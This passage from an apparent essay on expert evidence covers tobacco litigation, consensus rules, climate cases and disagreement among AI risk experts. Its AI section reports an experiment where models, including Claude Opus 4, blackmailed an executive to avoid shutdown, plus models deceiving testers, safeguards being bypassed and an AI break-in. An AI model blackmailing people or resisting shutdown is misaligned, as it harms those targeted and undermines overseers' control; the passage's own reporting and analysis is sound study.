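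Companies also attacked the evidence one study at a time. *Representation and Misrepresentation of Scientific Evidence in Contemporary Tobacco Regulation* examined what two companies sent the British government when it was considering plain cigarette packets. The companies judged individual studies against standards that no real study could meet and disregarded how consistently the studies agreed. Justice Stevens saw the same weakness in the *Joiner* majority's reasoning, but the companies had a commercial motive for it.

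The companies also argued that smokers were responsible for their own illnesses. In *Cipollone v. Liggett*, the first of the two losses, a New Jersey jury in 1988 awarded $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, who had died of lung cancer, but found her 80 percent responsible for her illness. Because jurors could accept that cigarettes kill and still blame the smoker, the companies' record in court doesn't reliably show how many jurors believed their scientists.

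Unlike jurors, lawmakers could postpone the question of whether cigarettes caused cancer. Tobacco was important to several states' economies, and cigarettes brought in tax revenue. In 1965 Congress required packets to carry a warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health" and barred states from requiring a different one. Members could then say they had acted, without having to answer that question. The argument that harm is unproven has lasted. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* reports that a grantee of the foundation, which was financed by Philip Morris International, opposed a ban on smoking in cars by telling a New Zealand committee that studies "have not proven" that smoke in a car causes disease.

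### What changed in the 1990s

Epidemiology was necessary but not sufficient to defeat the companies, since thirty years passed between the Surgeon General's report and their first serious legal losses. The new evidence came from the companies' internal documents. Merrell Williams, a paralegal who had worked on the files of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages, which had reached reporters and a professor in San Francisco by the spring of 1994. In one, from 1963, the company's top lawyer had written, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug."

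On April 14, 1994, the chief executives of seven tobacco companies appeared before a House subcommittee chaired by Henry Waxman, and each said under oath that he believed nicotine was not addictive. The hearing produced no new science, but within weeks the public could compare the testimony with Brown & Williamson's files. The Justice Department later investigated the executives for perjury but brought no charges. Perjury is hard to prove when the testimony is about what a witness believes.

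The plaintiffs also changed in 1994, when states began to sue for the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies could not argue that these plaintiffs had chosen to smoke. Minnesota's lawsuit forced them to hand over millions of pages of internal documents. In 1998 the companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years. They also had to dissolve the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research, as *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* notes.

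The memos helped jurors resolve a question that rival experts could not settle. A juror may not know which epidemiologist to trust, but can easily understand a company lawyer who writes that his firm sells an addictive drug. The rule on opposing-party statements let plaintiffs use such memos against the company that wrote them.

### United States v. Philip Morris

In September 1999 the federal government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two trade groups under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which Congress wrote mainly to fight organised crime. The suit accused them of conspiring for decades to deceive the public. Judge Kessler refused the companies' demand for a jury and decided the facts herself.

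The trial opened on September 21, 2004 (Gottlieb, Sweda and Guardino, *The United States Government's Racketeering Lawsuit against the Cigarette Industry*, 2005), and closing arguments ended on June 9, 2005 (JURIST, *Judge urges settlement in tobacco litigation*, 2005). In those nine months, 84 witnesses testified in person and 162 in writing, and the judge received almost 14,000 exhibits. Before the trial, she had barred eleven Philip Morris executives from testifying and imposed a $2.75 million penalty on the company because it had breached an order to preserve documents, according to a US Department of Justice case history.

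Each side attacked the loyalties of the other's experts. The government's opening witness, David Kessler (no relation to the judge), had led the Food and Drug Administration's investigation of nicotine in the 1990s and testified without pay. A lawyer for Brown & Williamson accused him of pursuing "a personal agenda", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firms Aim to Discredit Ex-FDA Chief*. The companies argued more generally that the government's experts were biased because they had spent their careers in public health.

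Judge Kessler called this argument "patently absurd". She wrote that it was equivalent to saying that nobody should believe the companies' experts because most had earned enormous sums from large corporations. In her view, being paid or supporting a cause was not enough to discredit an expert's sworn testimony, so she had to weigh what each witness said against the rest of the evidence. She did condemn the companies' lawyers for directing research and hiding who had paid for it. Her approach would suit any judge or legislator who hears experts with something to gain, but it took nine months of trial and a collection of documents that most courts never see.

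She ruled on August 17, 2006. Her opinion was 1,683 pages long, according to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *The RICO case turns 10 today* (2016). She found that the companies had lied about the health effects of smoking, addiction, their control of nicotine to keep people addicted, "light" cigarettes, marketing to the young, and secondhand smoke, and that they had suppressed research and documents. She rejected one accusation, that the companies had deliberately held back safer designs, because the government had not proved it.

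The penalties were mild compared with the findings. The government had sought $280 billion in past profits, but in 2005 the appeals court held that RICO lets a judge only prevent future violations. Kessler banned words such as "light" and "low tar" and ordered the companies to publish corrections and keep their litigation documents open to the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* called the ruling "a largely moral victory". On May 22, 2009, three appeals judges unanimously upheld most of it, but dismissed the trade groups and sent back four parts of the order. In June 2010 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al*. The parties litigated further over the wording of the corrections, which began to appear in November 2017, sixty-three years after the Frank Statement.

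It can be hard to tell funded research from manufactured doubt, as one disputed study shows. In 2003 the epidemiologists James Enstrom and Geoffrey Kabat reported that Californians who had never smoked but had married smokers were not significantly more likely to die of lung cancer or heart disease. The indoor air centre had paid for part of the work, and the government cited the study in the racketeering case. Critics also objected on scientific grounds that smoke was so common in offices and restaurants in 1959, when the study began, that the supposedly unexposed spouses had breathed plenty of it. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, Enstrom replied that his critics simply disliked his results, and that a leading government expert had not disclosed his own competing interests.

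In *Warning*, Phillips (2007) sided with Enstrom. His journal had invited papers about political threats to epidemiology, and every paper it received complained about anti-tobacco activists, while none complained about industry or government. A handful of submissions is weak evidence of which threat is more common. But Phillips was right that people can use a charge of industry funding to avoid an argument. The objection about exposure in 1959 is a much better reason to doubt the study than its funding.

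### The historians

Tobacco companies told jurors that everyone had known about the danger of smoking, while their scientists said that the danger was unproved. If smokers had understood the risk, they could hardly claim that anyone had deceived them. The companies hired historians to support this defence. Robert Proctor, a Stanford historian who has testified against the industry, had counted about forty of them by 2010, and only a few on the plaintiffs' side.

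These historians usually testified about what newspapers, magazines and schoolbooks had said. The coverage was real, and in a 1954 Gallup poll about nine in ten Americans said they had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer. But when Gallup asked that year whether smoking was one of the causes, only about four in ten said yes. The industry's campaign tried to make people doubt the warnings they had heard. Louis Kyriakoudes, another historian who has testified for smokers, reviewed the testimony in 2006 and criticised his colleagues for giving too little attention to what the companies had done to discredit the warnings.

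The historians' defenders replied that every defendant is entitled to experts, and that the historians had answered the question the lawyers asked them. That is a fair defence against a charge of lying but a less convincing defence of the history, because a scholar writing a book about what Americans knew about smoking would never leave out the largest effort to influence that knowledge.

### The "sound science" campaign and the rules on experts

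In January 1993 the Environmental Protection Agency classified secondhand smoke as a cause of cancer. In response, Philip Morris had a public relations firm create The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which also took up other industries' complaints about regulation so that it would not look like a tobacco group. Elisa Ong and Stanton Glantz reconstructed the campaign from company documents in 2001. They also described an effort to promote standards of "good epidemiology" under which regulators would disregard any increase in risk smaller than a doubling.

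Such a standard would have suited the companies well. The agency estimated that living with a smoker multiplied a nonsmoker's risk of lung cancer by about 1.19. By the formula used above, the chance that smoke caused a particular exposed victim's cancer is 0.19/1.19, or 16 percent, which is far too low to win most lawsuits. Yet the agency also estimated that this smoke caused about 3,000 deaths a year. The standard makes some sense for deciding one person's claim, but it would have stopped a regulator from acting to prevent those deaths.

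Some critics of the *Daubert* test suspect, with some evidence, that the tobacco industry was behind the stricter rules on experts. Years before *Daubert*, company lawyers in the *Cipollone* case asked the judge to screen the testimony of the plaintiff's addiction expert as novel science. The industry adopted the phrase "junk science" in the 1990s, and it helped fund the American Tort Reform Association, which has lobbied states for tougher expert rules.

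Nobody has shown that tobacco money produced the *Daubert* decision, and the dates make it implausible. The case began as a dispute over an anti-nausea drug, and the Supreme Court decided it in June 1993, some months before the coalition's public launch. Peter Huber, a lawyer at a conservative think tank, had already popularised the attack on "junk science" in a 1991 book, and judges were worried about expert testimony in cases over several drugs and chemicals. Tobacco money probably helped stricter rules spread after *Daubert*, but the industry's support doesn't make those rules bad.

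### How well the comparison fits AI

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared how the tobacco and technology industries funded universities, and argued that both increased their funding when public opinion turned against them and they faced the threat of legislation. They acknowledged that the analogy was imperfect and that they had chosen it partly to "leverage the negative gut reaction" to tobacco money. This admission is candid, but it is also a reason to treat the comparison with care, because disgust at cigarette companies is not evidence about other industries.

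The best case for the analogy starts from Panzer's memo, which recommended keeping the danger too uncertain for anyone to act on, without denying it. An AI company could do the same by admitting that AI is dangerous in general while disputing the evidence for each particular law or lawsuit. OpenAI's chief executive signed a statement about extinction in 2023, and the company's lawyers later called an expert's opinion on catastrophe speculative. Geoff Mulgan, a British policy scholar, argues in *The AI distraction playbook* (2026) that the industry has paid for ethics centres and safety testing mainly as an alternative to legislation. AI companies also control most of the evidence, as cigarette makers did.

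Interested parties may be taking part in the scientific debate without disclosing their interests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined an article on AI policy and reported that five of its seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies, including a vice president at Meta. Readers needed that information to judge the article, though the omission does not make it wrong. The tobacco files also give reason to expect that the most important evidence will surface late, through lawsuits.

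Tobacco executives, however, spent decades denying a danger that independent scientists had established, whereas the heads of several AI companies have themselves publicly warned about AI's dangers. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) adds that researchers with no company ties are just as worried, which would be surprising if the worry came from corporate marketing.

Interested funders also back both sides of the AI debate, which was not true of tobacco. *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026) describes two apparently opposed letters from within the industry. Philanthropists who fear an AI catastrophe pay for much of the research on it, while investors who fear regulation pay for campaigns against regulation. A legislator who discounts every expert with an interested funder may have almost no experts left to hear. Judge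 Kessler's approach works better if experts disclose who paid them, who chose the question, and whether the funder could have stopped publication.

The biggest difference between tobacco and AI risk is the evidence of harm. By 1964, epidemiologists could count the deaths from smoking, and it was no longer honest to call the harm unproven. An AI catastrophe has not happened, so a scientist who calls extinction from AI unproven is right, and comparing her to a tobacco witness is unfair unless there is evidence that she privately believes otherwise. But she would be wrong to conclude that lawmakers must wait for proof, since a legislature can act on a risk whose probability is well below one half.

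The analogy is much closer for injuries that have already occurred. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) applies it to the suits over chatbots and children. In those suits, a company may hold records of how many users were in distress and what its staff thought the product was doing to them, and a court can compare those records with the company's public statements.

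The same comparison would expose a company that exaggerated the risk. If an executive warned of catastrophe to win rules that hurt smaller rivals, while the company's internal forecasts showed negligible risk, that would be manufactured alarm and should be treated like manufactured doubt. No court has yet found either in an AI company's files.

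## Scientific consensus as evidence: the climate cases and the state of opinion on AI

A juror in a 1980s tobacco trial might hear one scientist say that smoking causes cancer and another say that nobody had proved it, without learning that nearly the whole field agreed with the first. Judge Learned Hand complained in 1901 that jurors were choosing between statements based on "an experience confessedly foreign in kind to their own". Hans and Saks (2018), in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, also quote the Ninth Circuit judges in the Bendectin case, who called themselves "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses". An obvious remedy is to tell the court what the rest of the field thinks. That has worked fairly well for climate change, but AI researchers agree about much less than climate scientists do.

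### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another without becoming an expert herself. He lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

1. the experts' arguments, including their answers to each other
2. whether other experts agree
3. how qualified people rate the two experts, which includes their degrees and other credentials
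4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

A novice usually can't check an expert's premises, but she can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none. Goldman treats this as a modest sign of greater knowledge and warns that a well-coached witness can give the same impression. An expert's interests are easier to discover. He cites a 1999 review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies.

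Track records may be the best evidence of the five. Few people today can check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to. If an astronomer has been right about many earlier eclipses, a novice has good reason to believe her about the next one, even without understanding her calculations.

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence than it seems if they copied each other. Suppose a scientist would endorse a claim 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. Her endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4, which takes a juror from even odds to 80 percent. If a second, equally reliable scientist runs a separate experiment and agrees, the odds multiply by 4 again and become 16 to 1, or 94 percent. A follower who believes whatever the first scientist believes would have agreed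 with her whether or not the claim was true, so his agreement leaves the odds unchanged.

In general, if X already believes a claim H, Y's agreement adds something only when

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

A colleague who adopts only 40 percent of X's opinions, true and false alike, still fails this test and adds nothing. But a colleague who checks X's argument for errors and finds none adds something, even though she started from X's work. So a juror needs to know how the experts came to agree as well as how many there are.

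The legal scholar Scott Brewer was more pessimistic in a 1998 article. He thought jurors would catch only the crudest errors of logic, and that a witness's manner was no guide to the truth. He thought credentials helped little, because a juror has to trust another expert to tell her which ones matter, and both sides usually hire people with good ones. Brewer concluded that a non-expert choosing between two sincere and equally credentialed experts would do no better on average than a coin toss. He considered such a verdict illegitimate even if it happened to be right, and wanted people trained in both law and science to decide these cases.

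His conclusion is hard to avoid if the juror has only the two witnesses to go on, but it is much less persuasive once she has good evidence of what the other experts in the field think.

### Cheng's consensus rule

In *The Consensus Rule* (2022), the law professor Edward Cheng proposes basing the whole law of scientific evidence on this kind of deference, because he thinks neither judges nor jurors can learn enough during a case to evaluate the science. In *Rosen v. Ciba-Geigy* (1996), Judge Richard Posner upheld the exclusion of testimony by a former chief of cardiology at the University of Chicago, who had linked a patient's heart attack to a nicotine patch. Cheng finds it "utterly bizarre" that a law professor should correct a professor of medicine on a medical question, and asks whether anyone would let the cardiologist correct Posner on the law.

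Under Cheng's proposed Rule 702A, if the relevant scientific community believes something, the jury must accept it as a fact. In a case about whether a drug causes a disease, jurors would decide only whether scientists believe that it does. Each side would still call its own witnesses, but they would testify about the field's opinion. Frye's general acceptance test, by contrast, mostly concerns methods, and judges use it to exclude witnesses. A judge applying Frye can also exclude a plaintiff's expert because the field is divided. Under Cheng's rule, jurors would decide for themselves when there was no consensus, though he thinks they should adopt an existing school of thought rather than invent their own theory.

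He defines consensus as something between a bare majority and unanimity. Some experts may disagree with the consensus view, but reasonable ones will accept that it represents their field. Lawyers could prove a consensus with reports from bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), systematic reviews, or an analysis of which papers cite which. The rule would apply only to facts, so scientists would decide whether people are warming the planet, while citizens would decide whether preventing it is worth the cost.

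The consensus can be wrong. For years, doctors dismissed Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's claim that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, and the two won a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2005. Cheng replies that such cases are famous because they are rare, and that a jury with two weeks to decide is unlikely to spot the next one. His position is harder to defend for fields that have never properly tested their own methods, such as some kinds of forensic science. He would still defer to them until other scientists break the consensus, though a defendant could remain in prison in the meantime. Goldman's point about independence suggests that courts would do better to give little weight to agreement among people who all learned the same untested doctrine. But courts would then have to judge the field for themselves, which Cheng wants to avoid.

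In *Further Thoughts on Cheng's Consensus Rule*, Schachtman, a lawyer who writes about scientific evidence, objects that the proposal discards the gatekeeping that the Supreme Court and Rule 702 established. He also expects endless fights over which expert community is relevant, such as whether a court should ask cardiologists or epidemiologists if a drug may cause heart attacks.

Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024), in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*, reply that disputes over which community is relevant would be no more endless than disputes over the science. They like Cheng's idea but don't trust jurors to carry it out, because each side would hire a witness to describe a different consensus. They propose that the judge hold a hearing before trial and tell the jury what the consensus is. If the judge found none, the Daubert test would apply as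 it does now. Judges could get better at resolving these disputes because they would see many over a career, whereas a juror usually sees one. This version seems more workable than Cheng's and closer to what judges have done with climate science.

### The carmakers and James Hansen

In 2005 Vermont adopted California's limits on greenhouse gases from new cars, and carmakers and dealers sued in federal court to block them. They argued that federal fuel economy law preempted the limits and that carmakers could not meet them. To show what the state had at stake, Vermont called the NASA climate scientist James Hansen, who testified about species extinction and the regional effects of warming, according to Quimbee's *Green Mountain Chrysler Plymouth Dodge Jeep v. Crombie*.

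The carmakers asked Judge William Sessions to exclude Hansen and two other experts, the forest scientist Barrett Rock and the engineer K. G. Duleep. Hansen's testimony is the most interesting because he was more worried than most climate scientists. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but it left out rapid changes in ice flow, which scientists could not yet model well. Hansen thought the ice sheets might break up quickly and raise the sea much further. Sessions admitted his testimony because Hansen could explain his reasons, which included evidence from past climates, and the Daubert test does not require an expert to hold the majority view.

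The carmakers' climate expert, John Christy, was a well-known critic of climate forecasts. At the 2007 trial he still agreed with the IPCC that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous fifty years, but he disputed how much good Vermont's rule would do. Man-made warming was therefore hardly in dispute, and the parties spent much of the sixteen-day trial on engines, costs and fuel economy.

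Sessions ruled for Vermont that September. He held that federal law did not override the state's limits, and found that the carmakers had not proved they could not comply. He wrote that the industry's ingenuity, "once put in gear, responds admirably to most technological challenges". The carmakers appealed but dropped the case after agreeing to national standards with the Obama administration.

An AI expert who is more worried than most of her colleagues could cite this case. A court may let her explain why she thinks the consensus understates the risk, though Cheng's rule would not require a jury to believe her.

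### Judge Alsup's tutorial

San Francisco and Oakland sued five oil companies in 2017 to make them pay for sea walls and other protection against rising seas. Judge William Alsup, who heard the cases in federal court, ordered both sides to give him a tutorial on climate science. He sent them questions in advance, including what caused the ice ages and why carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation when oxygen and nitrogen do not.

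On March 21, 2018, three scientists spoke for the cities: Myles Allen of Oxford, Gary Griggs of the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Donald Wuebbles of the University of Illinois. The oil companies called no scientist. Chevron's lawyer, Theodore Boutrous, gave the presentation and took most of it from the IPCC, including its finding that human influence was "extremely likely" to be the main cause of warming since the middle of the twentieth century. (The IPCC uses those words for a probability of at least 95 percent.) He said that Chevron accepted the consensus, but he stressed that the IPCC attributed emissions to economic activity and population growth, which puts the responsibility on everyone who burns oil, not just the companies that sell it.

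The other four companies said nothing. Alsup gave them two weeks to tell him whether they disagreed with Boutrous, so that they could not later say he had not spoken for them. Several scientists who doubted the consensus submitted their own papers, and Alsup asked who had funded them.

Alsup dismissed the suits in June 2018. "The issue is not over science," he wrote, since everyone agreed that fossil fuels had warmed the planet and raised the sea. He thought Congress and the president should decide who ought to pay. The Ninth Circuit set his ruling aside in 2020 because he had wrongly treated the cities' claims as federal, and the cases later returned to state court.

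When the company had to answer a judge's direct question in public at the tutorial, it found it easier to accept the IPCC's report than to attack it. Years of argument outside court had not achieved this, and the tutorial did so without a trial or sworn testimony.

### From warming to attribution

Even when everyone agrees that people have warmed the planet, a court must still decide who is responsible for a particular flood. Suppose a flood had a 1 percent chance of happening each year before the warming and has a 3 percent chance now. By the reasoning courts use for toxic chemicals, the share of the risk due to warming is (3 − 1)/3, or about 67 percent, so warming probably caused the flood. But a company responsible for 0.5 percent of the world's emissions accounts for only 0.5 percent of that 67 percent, or about a third of one percent of the risk. No emitter is likely to have caused the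 flood alone, so a court has to decide whether a small contribution is enough. Judges would benefit from guidance on this, but the Federal Judicial Center removed the climate chapter from its science manual in February 2026, a week after 24 state attorneys general objected to it (Schachtman 2026, *The FJC Retracts Climate Science Chapter in New Reference Manual*).

In *Held v. Montana*, sixteen young people argued that Montana had violated its constitution's guarantee of a "clean and healthful environment" by forbidding state agencies to consider greenhouse gases when they reviewed projects such as coal mines. Judge Kathy Seeley heard the case without a jury in June 2023. According to the Montana First Judicial District Court's *Minute Order Day 1* (2023), the first expert witness was Mae Nan Ellingson, who had helped to write the constitution. The climate scientist Steven Running followed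 her the same day. Others testified later about Montana's past climate, glaciers, children's health and renewable energy.

The plaintiffs also wanted the judge to read the written reports of Running and the climate scientist Cathy Whitlock. The judge had already turned down a similar request. When the plaintiffs asked again mid-trial, the State of Montana's *Brief in Opposition to Motion for Reconsideration to Admit the Expert Reports* (2023) called this "trial-by-report", since both experts had already testified for hours. The state had a point, because a lawyer can't cross-examine a document.

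Montana did little to contest the climate science. It had commissioned a report from Judith Curry, who has questioned how far people are responsible for climate change, but never called her. It relied instead on Terry Anderson, an economist, who testified about the state's share of emissions, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *Climate Science on Trial*. The plaintiffs objected that some of his figures were wrong and asked the judge to strike his testimony. She refused, but in her ruling that August she wrote that the testimony contained errors and gave it no weight.

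The state mainly argued that Montana was too small to matter. Its lawyer said in his opening statement that the global nature of the problem reduced the state to a "spectator". Peter Erickson, the plaintiffs' expert on emissions, responded with a broad count, including fuel that Montana produced or transported for others, of 166 million tons of carbon dioxide in 2019. That is about as much as Argentina emits, but less than half a percent of the world's emissions, roughly the share attributed to the power company in *Lliuya v. RWE*. Seeley found that every additional ton made the plaintiffs' injuries worse and that the state's emissions were a substantial factor.

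Montana's supreme court affirmed her ruling by six votes to one in December 2024. The state had not challenged her findings on climate science and argued mainly that the plaintiffs lacked standing, because striking down the law would not cool the planet. The majority rejected that argument, comparing it to asking whether you would jump off a bridge if everyone else did. The modest remedy helped the plaintiffs. The courts struck down the ban on considering greenhouse gases but did not order Montana to cut its emissions.

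In all three cases, the consensus took the basic science out of dispute. The parties still argued about who was responsible and what a court should do, and the answers depended as much on law as on science. Vermont was defending a regulation and Montana's plaintiffs relied on a constitutional right, while the California cities asked a judge to make an industry pay for a global problem.

### Neutral experts and experts questioned together

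If the problem is that each side hires its own experts, the court could appoint one itself. American judges have long had this power but seldom use it. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center surveyed federal trial judges for a study published in 1993. Of the 431 who replied, only 86, or 20 percent, had ever appointed an expert, and about half of those had done so just once, although most judges thought it could be useful. Cheng blames lawyers, who fear losing control of the case, and judges, who see appointing experts as foreign to their role.

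Judges in the same study described 58 disputes in which an appointed expert had given an opinion, and the outcome contradicted the expert in only two. This might mean that the experts were good or that the judges let them decide.

In the best-known American example, Judge Sam Pointer, who was overseeing thousands of federal lawsuits over silicone breast implants, appointed four scientists from different fields in 1996 to review the evidence. Two years later they reported no good evidence that the implants caused immune system diseases, and the Institute of Medicine agreed in 1999. By then manufacturers had already offered billions of dollars in settlements, and one, Dow Corning, had gone bankrupt.

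Australian courts often question the parties' experts together, which lawyers call "hot-tubbing". The experts first meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement of what they agree and disagree about. They then testify side by side while the judge leads the discussion and lets them question each other. England has adopted a version of this. Hazel Genn, who studied a small pilot in Manchester in 2012, reported that judges liked the method and thought it saved time. But nobody has shown that it leads to more accurate decisions, and a confident expert may dominate the discussion whether or not she is right. The Australian scholar Gary Edmond has warned against relying on judges' enthusiasm for the method.

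In civil-law countries, judges normally appoint the expert, as the German court did in *Lliuya*, and often choose from an official list. A party's own expert carries less weight. Appointment by the court removes the most obvious reason for bias but creates another, because experts who depend on courts for work may want to please them. In a 2014 survey in Bavaria by Benedikt Jordan and Ursula Gresser, nearly a quarter of the medical and psychological experts who replied said that a court had at some point hinted at the conclusion it wanted.

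A single neutral expert works well for a question the field has answered, such as whether implants cause disease. A judge who appointed one expert on the chance of an AI catastrophe would largely determine the answer by choosing the expert. Questioning several experts together would be better, because it would at least show the court where researchers disagree and why.

### What AI researchers agree on

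The *International AI Safety Report* is the nearest thing AI has to an IPCC report. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and its second edition appeared in February 2026. It is much newer than the IPCC's reports, which go through several rounds of review and have summaries that governments approve line by line. An opposing lawyer would certainly also point out that Bengio has warned about catastrophic risk for years. But the report reviews published research, describes disagreements and makes no policy recommendations, so a court could reasonably treat it as evidence of what the field accepts.

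Two of its conclusions have wide support. One is that AI systems sometimes misbehave in tests, including by deceiving people and exploiting loopholes in the tests. In June 2025, Anthropic described an experiment in which it gave 16 models from several companies control of a fictional firm's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of the trials.

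Researchers disagree about what such experiments mean. In 2025, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute compared them to 1970s research that seemed to show apes learning language. The ape researchers had relied on striking anecdotes and read human intentions into their animals, and Summerfield's team thought some AI studies made the same mistakes. Anthropic had also designed its scenario to leave the model few options besides blackmail. These criticisms are about why the models behave as they do and how often they would do it elsewhere, not whether they produced the blackmail messages. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 has since shown that serious misbehaviour can spread beyond a test.

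The other widely accepted conclusion is that current methods of controlling AI are imperfect. The UK institute reported in December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested. The safeguards had improved, however. Finding a way to get dangerous biological information took about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Even Yann LeCun, perhaps the best-known critic of the idea that AI might wipe out humanity, has argued that nobody can make today's language models fully controllable. Goldman would give this agreement extra weight because LeCun is plainly not following Bengio.

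In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and about 70 percent wanted AI safety research to get more priority. In a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, which Severin Field published in 2025, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek power and avoid being shut down. Many of the experts whose opinions a lawyer might count have therefore not studied one of the main arguments for catastrophe.

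Five months before the Hugging Face incident, the 2026 international report also concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for the most serious forms of loss of control, although they were improving. The incident gives some reason to doubt that conclusion but does not refute it, because the incident fell far short of leaving humanity unable to regain control.

### No agreed probability

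Researchers' estimates of the chance of catastrophe vary enormously, and small changes in the question can change the answers a lot. AI Impacts asked one group of researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent. It asked another group, chosen at random, for the probability that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. The second probability should be no higher than the first, since loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, but the median answer was 10 percent. The researchers evidently did not have a settled figure in mind.

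The researchers' predicted dates were just as unstable. They gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, they gave a date of 2116. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date for tasks at 2060. In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 people and found that 76 percent thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce human-level AI. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and the same people might answer differently today.

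Only about 15 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited took part. If 40 percent of them gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction (the actual share was between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question), they would make up 6 percent of everyone invited. Because nobody knows what the other 85 percent think, the true share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 6 to 91 percent. The organisers tried to limit this problem by paying participants and saying little about the topic in the invitation. The true share is therefore probably not near either extreme, but a lawyer would be right to ask about the low response rate.

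In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on the risk of human extinction. They included specialists in AI and other dangers, as well as "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events a few months or years ahead. They worked in teams and tried to persuade one another for several months, but at the end the AI specialists still thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

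| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly severe loss of power | 5% |
| A separate group of AI researchers | 2023 | The same outcome, because people cannot control AI | 10% |
| AI specialists in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

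Goldman would ask which group had the better record, and on AI neither record looks good. Participants in the tournament also estimated the chance that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put it at 2.3 percent and the AI specialists at 8.6 percent, and it happened in July 2025. That is some reason to distrust low estimates of how fast AI will improve. It is weaker evidence about extinction, and the institute found no clear relationship between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

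### Why they disagree

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, has estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity within about thirty years. He points out that copies of a digital system can share what they learn almost instantly, which people cannot do, and that there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Bengio worries mainly about systems that pursue goals of their own. Such a system would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not achieve its goals afterwards. Nobody knows how to guarantee that those goals match what its makers intended.

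LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio in 2018, replies that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. People want power because evolution made them social animals, he says, and engineers do not have to build that desire into a machine. He expects gradual improvements in design to make AI safe, as they did jet engines. He has also argued that language models lack the understanding of the world they would need to be dangerous. That argument has become harder to sustain as AI agents have improved, but his argument about dominance does not depend on how capable current systems are.

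Bengio answers the first argument by saying that a machine can seek power without desiring it for its own sake, if power is useful for its other goals. The blackmail experiment offers some support for this, subject to Summerfield's warnings. LeCun's comparison with jet engines works only if early failures are small enough to learn from, which the two sides dispute.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They wrote that a probability can come from the record of similar past events, a well-tested theory, or someone's judgment, and that extinction from AI has no past cases and no such theory, which leaves only judgment. They also expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt.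 Their criticism of the estimates is convincing, but it applies to very low estimates as much as to high ones.

A juror who tried to choose among these people by their credentials would soon be in the position Brewer described. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun won the same prize for related work, and all three are sincere. Hinton and Bengio outnumber LeCun, but this means little, especially since the two have discussed the subject for years and signed the same public statements.

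More discussion may not help either. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics spend eight weeks studying each other's arguments. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The groups were much closer on the chance of a broader set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, which the worried group put at 40 percent and the sceptics at 30. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI would become dangerous.

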